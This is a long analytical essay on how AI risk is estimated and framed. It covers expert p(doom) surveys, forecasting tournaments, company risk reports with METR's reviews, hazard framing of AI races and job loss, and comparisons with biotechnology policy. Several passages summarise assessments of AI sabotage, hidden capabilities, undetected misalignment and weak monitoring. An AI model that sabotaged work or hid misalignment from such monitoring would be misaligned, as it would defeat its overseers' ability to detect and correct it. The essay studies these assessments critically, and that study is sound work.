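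Wording affected the forecasts of timing even more. On average, the researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison.

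Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, but argue that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate and that few people know the technology better. Averaging cancels out errors that point in different directions, but it keeps any error that most of the profession shares.

The team also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 38 per cent a faster one and 27 per cent the current one. Another question was how far misunderstandings of AI research explain people's concerns about future risks from AI. More than half answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This is the deficit model's explanation of people's concerns, though the profession's own median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5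 per cent.

Individual estimates range from 99 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey designed to explain this spread, which found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. This may well be true, but it attributes experts' scepticism to a lack of knowledge, much as officials once explained opposition to GM food. Some researchers may have chosen not to study the theory because they thought it speculative.

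Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a public event at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version of the first question in the table. Their median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The audience had chosen to attend, the new wording included "unimpeded", and AI had advanced considerably in the intervening two years. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the tenfold difference from the earlier result.

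### The tournament and its successor

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on one-off answers by making people defend them. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts on AI and other threats and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading one another. The institute published the results in 2023.

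In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind, but use its results to argue against estimating such probabilities at all. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them said 1 per cent or less. Participants were paid to argue with each other for months, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

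The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains, this lets analysts track how each expert's views change and see who responds best to new evidence. This improves on surveys that ask a new sample each time, where a shift in the median may only mean that different people replied. The panel works best for questions that events will answer within a few years, so it can test a forecast of extinction only indirectly.

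### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to the people affected. An insurer could explain the price of car insurance by pointing to accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call this kind of comparison group a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

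A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can work out from thousands of observed small impacts how often large ones occur. They can also calculate from nuclear test data how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns are what people will invent and what governments will do.

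Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accurate forecasts on other questions are weak grounds for trusting someone with neither a record nor a theory. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1 per cent, so that a one-in-a-million danger comes out ten thousand times too high. They calculate that, on the usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened), it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to show which was better. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anybody answers.

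They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Some scoring rules give an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. The critics set aside the reasons why forecasters might instead guess too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must prove the case. Beck's questions about who must prove what apply here, and where to place the burden of proof is a political choice. People who think AI companies are imposing a danger on everybody else would place it on the companies.

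Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an example of experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague feelings. They accept forecasting for nearer and better-defined questions, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending, provided the forecasters explain their reasoning. They think governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

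The two developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because businesses and institutions adapted slowly. They reject the idea that AI determines its own future, which puts them close to constructivism, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control. On policy, they recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, since the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

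### Can anyone do without a number?

One reader replied to the 2024 essay that an uncertain risk could be higher than estimated as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgment of probability. They call Khan's 15 per cent estimate about a thousand times higher than a figure they would label optimistic, which puts their own threshold for optimism near one in 7,000. *AI as Normal Technology* contains no probabilities, but it describes its forecast as the median outcome, so by their own account a good part of the remaining probability lies in faster and stranger futures.

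Carlsmith argues that people who can influence the future place "bets" on it through their actions, whether or not they write down a forecast. This is right, but an action usually reveals much less than a number about how large someone thinks a risk is. A government might require companies to report accidents whether it thought the risk was 0.1 or 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor advise looking for policies of that sort, but their advice is less useful when a policy is expensive and whether to adopt it depends on the size of the risk, as with a halt to AI development.

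Another reply is that forecasting skill can be measured on ordinary questions, and that some forecasters have earned trust on questions that events have already settled. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports error scores for one such set of questions, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The median forecast of a small group of superforecasters scored 0.111, against 0.145 for members of the public. An AI forecasting system did about as well as the superforecasters.

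Forecasters' record on AI is worse. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI roughly a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it roughly 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The 0.38 per cent estimate for extinction could still be right, since AI can advance quickly without causing extinction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that anyone who relied on the tournament at all should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, and the superforecasters were further off on the Olympiad question.

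A second commenter raised a problem that better forecasters could not remove. An asteroid's course does not depend on people, so scientists can calculate the risk as though nobody will act and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline, because there would be no AI if nobody acted. Companies also make their systems more controllable as part of normal business, because customers want products that work. Any probability of AI catastrophe therefore includes a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and readers seldom learn what that forecast is.

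### Who uses numbers and who uses words

Porter's history suggests that officials turn to calculation when they are distrusted, while members of secure professions can rely on their own discretion. At first sight, AI fits this pattern well. Carlsmith, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute all worked outside the leading AI companies and published numbers, while the companies mostly publish qualitative judgments.

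Anthropic is a good example because it has published more of its reasoning than most. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks a similar judgment into a chain of claims. Strong hidden capabilities are "unlikely", severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and if it did exist, staff would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument is built much like Carlsmith's, but it uses adjectives where he gave percentages, so readers cannot multiply the steps into an overall probability. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*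 (2026), the company raised its rating for one group of risks from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Readers cannot tell from those ratings how much the risk had grown.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, does much of the outside checking. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which used information the companies had not published. METR has also reviewed individual Anthropic reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, found the evidence generally clear. Its later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

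Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their different reasons matter more than their agreement with the rating, because if limited capability keeps the risk low, the rating will go out of date as the models improve.

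Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The following month METR published work based on far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to keep back information that could speed up other developers.

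The Victorian actuaries Porter describes also preferred to settle matters in private, but Anthropic's reason is structural. A company in a race has reason to hide evidence about its own risks, because that evidence can help its rivals. That leaves outsiders to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues against stopping there, although she works for METR. She finds the companies' claims too general to verify or disprove, and wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Her demand resembles the outside pressure that Porter described, but a headline probability would not satisfy her.

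Porter's theory fits the outsiders' numbers less well. It describes public rules that lead everyone to the same figure, but two careful people can use Carlsmith's method and get 1.6 and 13 per cent. Carlsmith was also not defending himself against a suspicious public, and wrote that the people he talked to most about the subject already shared his concern. Insiders and outsiders do not divide neatly over the use of numbers either. Among the outsiders, METR uses words such as "low", and Narayanan and Kapoor want fewer numbers, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going really, really badly.

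Amodei's figure was a personal opinion that bound nobody. A company that printed "3 per cent" in an official report would be admitting how much danger it was willing to impose on other people, and would have to justify it. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer the word "low", though there is also an honest case that no figure would mean much. Congress made the US Army Corps of Engineers weigh costs against benefits for its dams. California and the European Union require large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, but neither makes them state the size of the risk or the benefit that would justify it.

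## Races and job loss described as hazards, 2023–2026

Carlsmith could multiply his six probabilities only because he had first described an AI takeover as an event that either will or will not happen by 2070. Governments and researchers do something similar, usually without the arithmetic, when they call an AI race or job loss a risk. Their choice of description limits the questions that can be answered with a number.

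### The five parts of a hazard statement

A complete hazard statement includes an event, its probability and severity, the people exposed, and a mitigation, meaning anything that would make the event rarer or less harmful. Rasmussen's reactor study covered most of these elements. Race dynamics and job displacement fit the same form.

| | Race dynamics | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A company cuts testing to beat a rival and releases a dangerous system | AI takes over work faster than the workers find other jobs |
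| Probability | The chance of this within, say, five years | The chance of this within, say, five years |
| Severity | Deaths, or damage in dollars | Jobs or income lost |
| People exposed | Anyone the system can harm | Workers whose tasks AI can do |
| Mitigation | Testing rules, fines, agreements between companies | Retraining, unemployment pay, slower deployment |

A regulator who fills in the first column knows what to measure, and a labour ministry that fills in the second knows whom to help first. People can still argue about how likely the event is, how bad it would be, who would suffer most, and whether the remedy works and is worth its cost. Other questions have no row in the table:

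- Who decided to enter the race, and who could call it off?
- Do people want what the companies are racing to build?
- Who owns the systems, and who gets the money they save?
- Should some work stay with people even if AI can do it more cheaply?

The wording of the event can also leave out the people who make the decision. "AI may displace 10,000 workers" sounds like a flood warning, while "Employers may dismiss 10,000 workers and use AI instead" identifies the people the workers could ask for a reason.

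Dropping these questions matters most when the mitigation succeeds. In the example by Askell and colleagues, a fine led both firms to test fully, which removed the chance of an accident. An analyst could then consider the risk resolved, even though the firms would still be competing to release the product and nobody would have asked whether people who will never buy it want it to exist.

Risk analysts can fairly reply that they are free to write "do not build it" under mitigation, and that the row for exposed people gives them a place to ask who bears the harm. If the danger is large enough, they will also have to ask whether the benefits justify it. But they question a product's purpose only when it is dangerous. The table has no place for the objection that a perfectly safe product is pointless, or that a company should not decide alone.

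### Equal job losses, unequal gains

Suppose a region has 10,000 call-centre workers who each earn $50,000 a year, and there is a 40 per cent chance that their employers will replace them all with AI. The expected job loss is 0.4 × 10,000, or 4,000. Replacing the workers would save the employers $400 million a year, because wages come to $500 million and the AI would cost $100 million to run. For simplicity, assume that none of the workers finds another job in the first year.

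Under one policy, the employers keep the whole saving. Under another, a levy takes half of it and pays each dismissed worker $20,000. The employers still save $200 million, so they are just as likely to make the change. Expected job loss is therefore 4,000 under both policies, so an official who looks only at that figure has no basis for choosing between them.

A good analyst would notice this and measure severity in lost income instead. The workers' expected loss is then 0.4 × $500 million, or $200 million, under the first policy and 0.4 × $300 million, or $120 million, under the second. This measure is better, but it can't distinguish the second policy from a third in which the government pays the same $20,000 out of a sales tax and employers keep their saving.

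| | Employers keep the saving | Levy on the saving | Sales tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected job loss | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Workers' expected loss of income | $200 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Employers' gain if they switch to AI | $400 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Who pays the dismissed workers | Nobody | Employers | Shoppers |

The levy and the sales tax now score the same on both measures of risk, although they differ by $200 million in who benefits from the machines. The analyst could add shoppers as another exposed group, then employers' profits, and eventually have a full account of everyone's gains and losses. Economists produce such accounts, and governments should ask for them. But an account that includes gains is no longer a hazard statement, and someone has to decide that the gains are worth counting.

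### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The form may omit these questions even if people consider them in practice, so official documents need checking. The most authoritative is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The series is a clear example of risk framing, since governments started it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain so that institutions could act on AI's risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood".

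Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, which is close to what other researchers call structural risk. Under this heading they cover the labour market and human autonomy, including whether people who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking critically.

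The pages on labour cite an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. An exposed job is one whose tasks AI could perform or help with, so the estimate is not a forecast of job losses. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, while other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent in the four months after ChatGPT appeared, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent.

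In one paragraph on inequality, Bengio and colleagues write that AI may shift earnings from workers to capital owners, such as shareholders, and may help rich countries more than poor ones. They treat who gains as one possible effect among several, and do not return to it when they discuss remedies. Those remedies are slower deployment, AI designed to create new tasks for people, better monitoring, and retraining, for which they found mixed evidence. They do not discuss taxes on AI profits, union bargaining or shared ownership. They see the central challenge for policymakers as supporting workers "without stalling productivity growth". But they do treat the pace of deployment as something people can choose, which is one of Wynne's upstream questions.

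Bengio and colleagues discuss competition under "market failures", in a later chapter on why risks are hard to manage, rather than among the systemic risks. They give much the same reasons as Askell and colleagues for why companies cut corners, and say that countries face a similar choice. The explanation is sound and partly about fairness, since it concerns costs that companies impose on others. But in this account a race matters because it gets in the way of safety, so the natural remedy is to correct the companies' incentives and let them carry on.

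Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they cover less ground than in 2025, when they also discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Both decisions are defensible. China, Germany and Saudi Arabia all nominated advisers, and they are unlikely to agree on who should own AI. A description of the evidence that all of them can use is valuable, and politicians remain free to discuss ownership elsewhere, though they may not.

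### The charge that catastrophe crowds out everything else

Several critics think politicians are discussing the wrong things, and that the AI industry wants it that way. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, begins with a meeting in New York in December 1953, where American cigarette executives chose to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found another way to escape regulation, by flooding the debate with dangers that may arise in the future.

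Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" covers many different technologies, and that people who talk about it as a single agent with a will of its own overlook the companies, workers and data centres behind it. Critics who fear that AI might end civilisation can therefore help advertise the companies' products, because their warnings imply that the products are very powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues from industry leaders' statements that promises about a distant future are especially durable because nobody can check them, and that they present private companies as the proper stewards of humanity's future.

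The point about agency is persuasive, and applies to "AI may displace 10,000 workers" as much as to extinction. The charge that such warnings are strategic is harder to prove. A company can profit from a warning that is sincere or true, and people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Tobacco companies denied that their product was harmful, whereas a company that calls its own product dangerous gives legislators a reason to act. Researchers have tried in several ways to test whether talk of catastrophe has pushed other subjects aside, which is the question that matters for policy.

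Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it. Another was by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harm to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text described, whose interests and values it put first, what role it gave science, and how much choice it left to people. They concluded that all three present the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy, and that this makes fewer policies seem possible.

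The paper treats the manifestos as examples of sociotechnical imaginaries, Jasanoff's term for shared, institutionally backed visions of a desirable future reached through science and technology. An investor's manifesto does not clearly meet that definition yet. The paper also uses one text to represent each camp and, as it acknowledges, does not explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

They call DAIR the only one of the three to centre on refusal, the principle that people may decide not to build something, but their own account of MIRI supports a different conclusion. They report that MIRI wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence. MIRI bases this demand entirely on danger and has much less to say about who should hold power. Still, MIRI, whose text is the most concerned with catastrophe, asks directly whether anyone should build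 the technology.

For a larger study, *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 for articles on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They removed duplicates and articles that only touched on the subject, which reduced the 233 results to 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

Probabilities and dates were very common in these papers. Bareis and colleagues call them "technologies of distance", Porter's phrase for numbers that carry authority because they seem impersonal. Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that any AI future depends on, such as investment, chips, infrastructure, regulation and the power of large companies. One exception, by Leggett, compared the corporate economy to a superintelligence already out of control, arguing that it manipulates people in pursuit of a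 return on capital.

This is good evidence that a body of academic writing treats AI as something that develops by itself, but weaker evidence about the wider field. Bareis and colleagues accept that journals in the two databases do not represent every view. Critical writers seem to publish elsewhere, as do many of the people who worry about catastrophe. Carlsmith's report and the paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, which both discuss incentives at length, did not appear in such journals. The search terms were also more likely to find papers about rogue AI than papers about races.

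Bareis and colleagues go further, claiming that resources spent on one future are necessarily taken from other problems, but they did not measure this. Their examples of political influence are also loose. They credit Andreessen's ties to the US vice president with helping bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen's manifesto because it attacks warnings about such risk.

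In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the sense of ethnicity.

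Part of that gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models that ethics meant research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and that safety meant research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took these definitions, which they describe as their main design decision, from current usage, so the classification does reflect how institutions divide the subject. Company safety frameworks mostly follow the same division, though Silva and Oduro found two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, that include discrimination. The figures do not show that safety research grew at the expense of ethics research, because both could have grown.

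### Do stories about extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content rather than style.

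The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. People who had read about extinction rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing it, on a five-point scale. They did not consistently worry less about present harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. That result is consistent with a true drop of about a fifth of a point, but not a much larger one. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, and job losses were among their main worries.

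The experiments are large and well designed, and they are strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim. Their main limitation is that they measure worry, which is not scarce in the way that political time is. A respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a parliament cannot spend the same time on both. The experiments also showed respondents only a handful of headlines, which is much less than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also distinguishes worry from political time, and treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

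Oldenburg and Papyshev studied texts, as did Bareis and colleagues, while Hoes and Gilardi studied public attitudes. None of them measured how risk language affects government agendas.

### What governments discuss

The closest measurement from 2026 is in *Regulating AI*, where Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees on AI. Eighteen had published a report, and the researchers compared the risks in these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks compiled from 65 earlier documents.

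| Risk | Share of research documents in the repository | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Of the 18 reports, eight (44 per cent) discussed jobs, about the same share as among researchers, but only three (16 per cent) mentioned who benefits and one (5 per cent) mentioned the race. Migineishvili and colleagues also judged that the reports largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. They connect this with a style of regulation in which regulators assume people will adopt a technology and then look for ways to reduce its harms. New Jersey's committee, for instance, argued that the state could not wait until people understood generative AI better.

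Wynne or Jasanoff would have predicted this, but the table does not support blaming it on talk of catastrophe. No committee mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, so fear of that cannot have crowded out the question of who benefits. The vocabulary of risk does not exclude that question either. The repository lists unfair distribution of benefits as a risk, and 41 per cent of its source documents mention it. The committees' membership and aims explain more. Eleven of the 18 wanted to make their states more competitive. New Jersey's committee took advice from 35 outsiders, 19 from industry and three from civic groups.

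The study is limited because one researcher matched the risks to the catalogue, consulting others when needed, and because a passing mention counted as much as a chapter. The catalogue also consists of documents written to classify risks, so it is bound to contain more risks than a general report.

Two studies of national and European politics give a similarly mixed picture. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so the agenda included present harms, but no hearing was about jobs in general. Goldmann and Plümer studied European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT appeared, according to *How the European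 Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from CAIS, the German institute where Goldmann works. This suggests that the best-known warnings of extinction, which came in 2023, did not narrow the Parliament's debate or widen it much.

### Did risk open the debate?

Defenders of risk language can reply that the critics are comparing it with an ideal debate about purpose that politicians were not having. AlphaGalileo's *Hardly any politicians ask critical questions about artificial intelligence* describes Malmborg's study of political documents and debates in the EU, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland from before the release of ChatGPT. Politicians of every party wanted more AI and treated it as a development beyond political control, and almost none asked critical questions. Malmborg adds that more critical voices have emerged since. *When Politicians Talk AI* found a steep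 rise in debate about AI after ChatGPT in the legislatures of the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Switzerland, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation.

The best single example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with threats to humanity, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute warned that people might lose control of civilisation. It also asked whether we should automate away all jobs, including fulfilling ones, and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. The danger gave it a reason to raise these upstream questions. The companies did not pause, but the letter is hard to reconcile with the view that hazard language always hides the people making the choices.

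The argument had spread further by July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that London politicians had formally recognised AI as a threat to national and global security. The article quoted a complaint that leading companies are racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it could threaten humanity, which is an objection to the race itself. The drawback of calling AI a security threat is that security agencies look for attackers and weaknesses, and are not expected to ask who should own the savings from automation.

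Opposition to data centres fits neither side's argument as well. Luccioni and LaCroix list places that have temporarily halted construction, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, and describe the issue as one of the most bipartisan in the American elections of November 2026. Local people were deciding whether to have data centres at all. They usually talked about electricity, water and land, which are hazards of a kind, but they did not need an estimate of catastrophe to object. Luccioni and LaCroix think that much of the wider pushback against AI is too vague about its target.

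The timing also makes it hard to credit risk language with starting the political debate about AI. ChatGPT, the pause letter and many new products all arrived within a few months, and politicians might have started arguing about AI without any warnings of disaster. Because no legislature had the products without the warnings, comparing legislatures can't separate these causes.

Talk of job loss may do more than talk of extinction to bring people into politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper argues that such worries about jobs and children can create "policy demand" for structural measures. It is partly a guide to persuasion, and survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but its ranking matches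 Hoes and Gilardi's.

Worry about job loss may not lead to structural measures. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analysed what politicians in 33 parliaments say about AI and work. Job displacement and insecure income made up 53.1 per cent of what they said about threats. A further 14.8 per cent was about falling behind in the AI economy, so the danger these politicians saw in a race was losing it. When they discussed regulation, the leading subject, at 36.1 per cent, was protection for copyright, the media and the creative industries. Writers and musicians may do well because the law already treats their work as property, which gives them a claim on the money AI companies make from it. Call-centre workers who lose their jobs to AI have no such claim, and estimating how many will lose their jobs does not give them one.

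## How countries differ, from biotechnology to AI, 2005–2026

Officials in different countries often treat different concerns as risks. Countries also differ on whether a dismissed call-centre worker has any claim on the savings from AI. Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union. The three countries had the same science and broadly similar economies, yet they restricted different things for different reasons. Jasanoff looked for the explanation in how each country decides what to believe.

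### One technology, three sets of rules

Jasanoff's name for these habits is civic epistemology. As Jasanoff explains in *Civic Epistemologies*, it covers the culturally specific ways in which a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. Surveys of scientific literacy ask whether individuals know that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Jasanoff asked how a whole society settles which claims everybody can rely on. The philosopher Jaana Eigi (2013), in *Knowing things in common*, lists the six dimensions on which Jasanoff compared countries. In shortened form, her answers were:

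| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes public knowledge | Competing interest groups | Trusted people with a record of public service | Institutions that represent parts of society |
| How experts answer to the public | Through the courts, because people distrust them | Through personal trust | Through trust in their official roles |
| How they show that a claim is true | Public technical demonstrations | Evidence that common sense can recognise | Reasoning by qualified experts |
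| What makes a decision objective | Formal analysis and numbers | Agreement after consultation | Agreement among representatives of the relevant views |
| What makes someone an expert | Professional skill | Experience | Training, skill and experience |
| How open expert bodies are | Open | It varies | Mostly closed |

Jasanoff's *Restoring reason* compares two inquiries in which the British and American styles are easy to recognise. A senior judge led the British inquiry into BSE. It produced an account of the facts that hardly anyone disputed and declined to name villains. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. It kept to a dry reconstruction of events, avoided matters that might divide the parties, and concluded that the intelligence agencies had failed to put their information together. Each inquiry gave the kind of answer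 its own public already tended to find credible.

The White House said in a 1986 policy that existing laws were adequate for biotechnology because genetic engineering only extended older ways of altering plants and animals. American regulators therefore focused on products, asking whether a particular crop was safe and paying little attention to how a company had made it. Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) points out that the same document promised exciting innovation, so officials described the technology as familiar when they regulated it and as new when they promoted it.

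Britain treated genetic manipulation as a new process that needed its own supervision, and relied on expert bodies to provide it. Germans tended to see it as a joint programme of science, industry and the state. After the Nazi period they had good reason to fear such alliances, and parliament tried to control this one with strict and detailed laws.

When Jasanoff was writing, the United States, Britain and Germany regulated the use of human embryos differently. Private American fertility clinics decided for themselves which tests to offer and advertised the selection of a baby's sex. President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, but private research could continue. Britain licensed clinics through a national authority and allowed research on embryos for about 14 days, until the first sign of a nervous system. German doctors could create no more than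 three embryos at a time and had to implant all of them, so there were no spare embryos. German scientists could import stem cells, but only those produced before a fixed date.

Jasanoff concluded that these arrangements affect how much citizens can debate the purposes of innovation. Citizens had the fewest opportunities in the United States, which welcomed innovation most. The British argued mainly about facts, such as what engineered crops would do to the countryside. Only the Germans debated the moral and political questions at length in public, which led to rules that some people thought unacceptably restrictive.

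Germany's debate had limits too. A 1990 law required a public hearing before anyone released genetically engineered organisms, and the first hearing concerned a field of petunias. Eigi recounts that the researchers came to discuss the petunias' risks and benefits, while environmental activists wanted to discuss whether genetic engineering was necessary or justifiable at all. Each side thought the other was missing the point. The authorities approved the experiment, and a few years later the government withdrew the requirement for hearings, which critics said the public had misused. The dispute resembles those Wynne described, even though Jasanoff thought Germany was the country most open to questions of purpose.

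### Containment and development

Civic epistemology concerns how a nation judges claims about a technology, but it explains little about what the nation wants the technology for. Jasanoff and the historian Sang-Hyun Kim proposed the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary partly to fill this gap. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim 2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and needed "containment". The South Korean government pursued "atoms for development", which made reactors part of building a modern nation.

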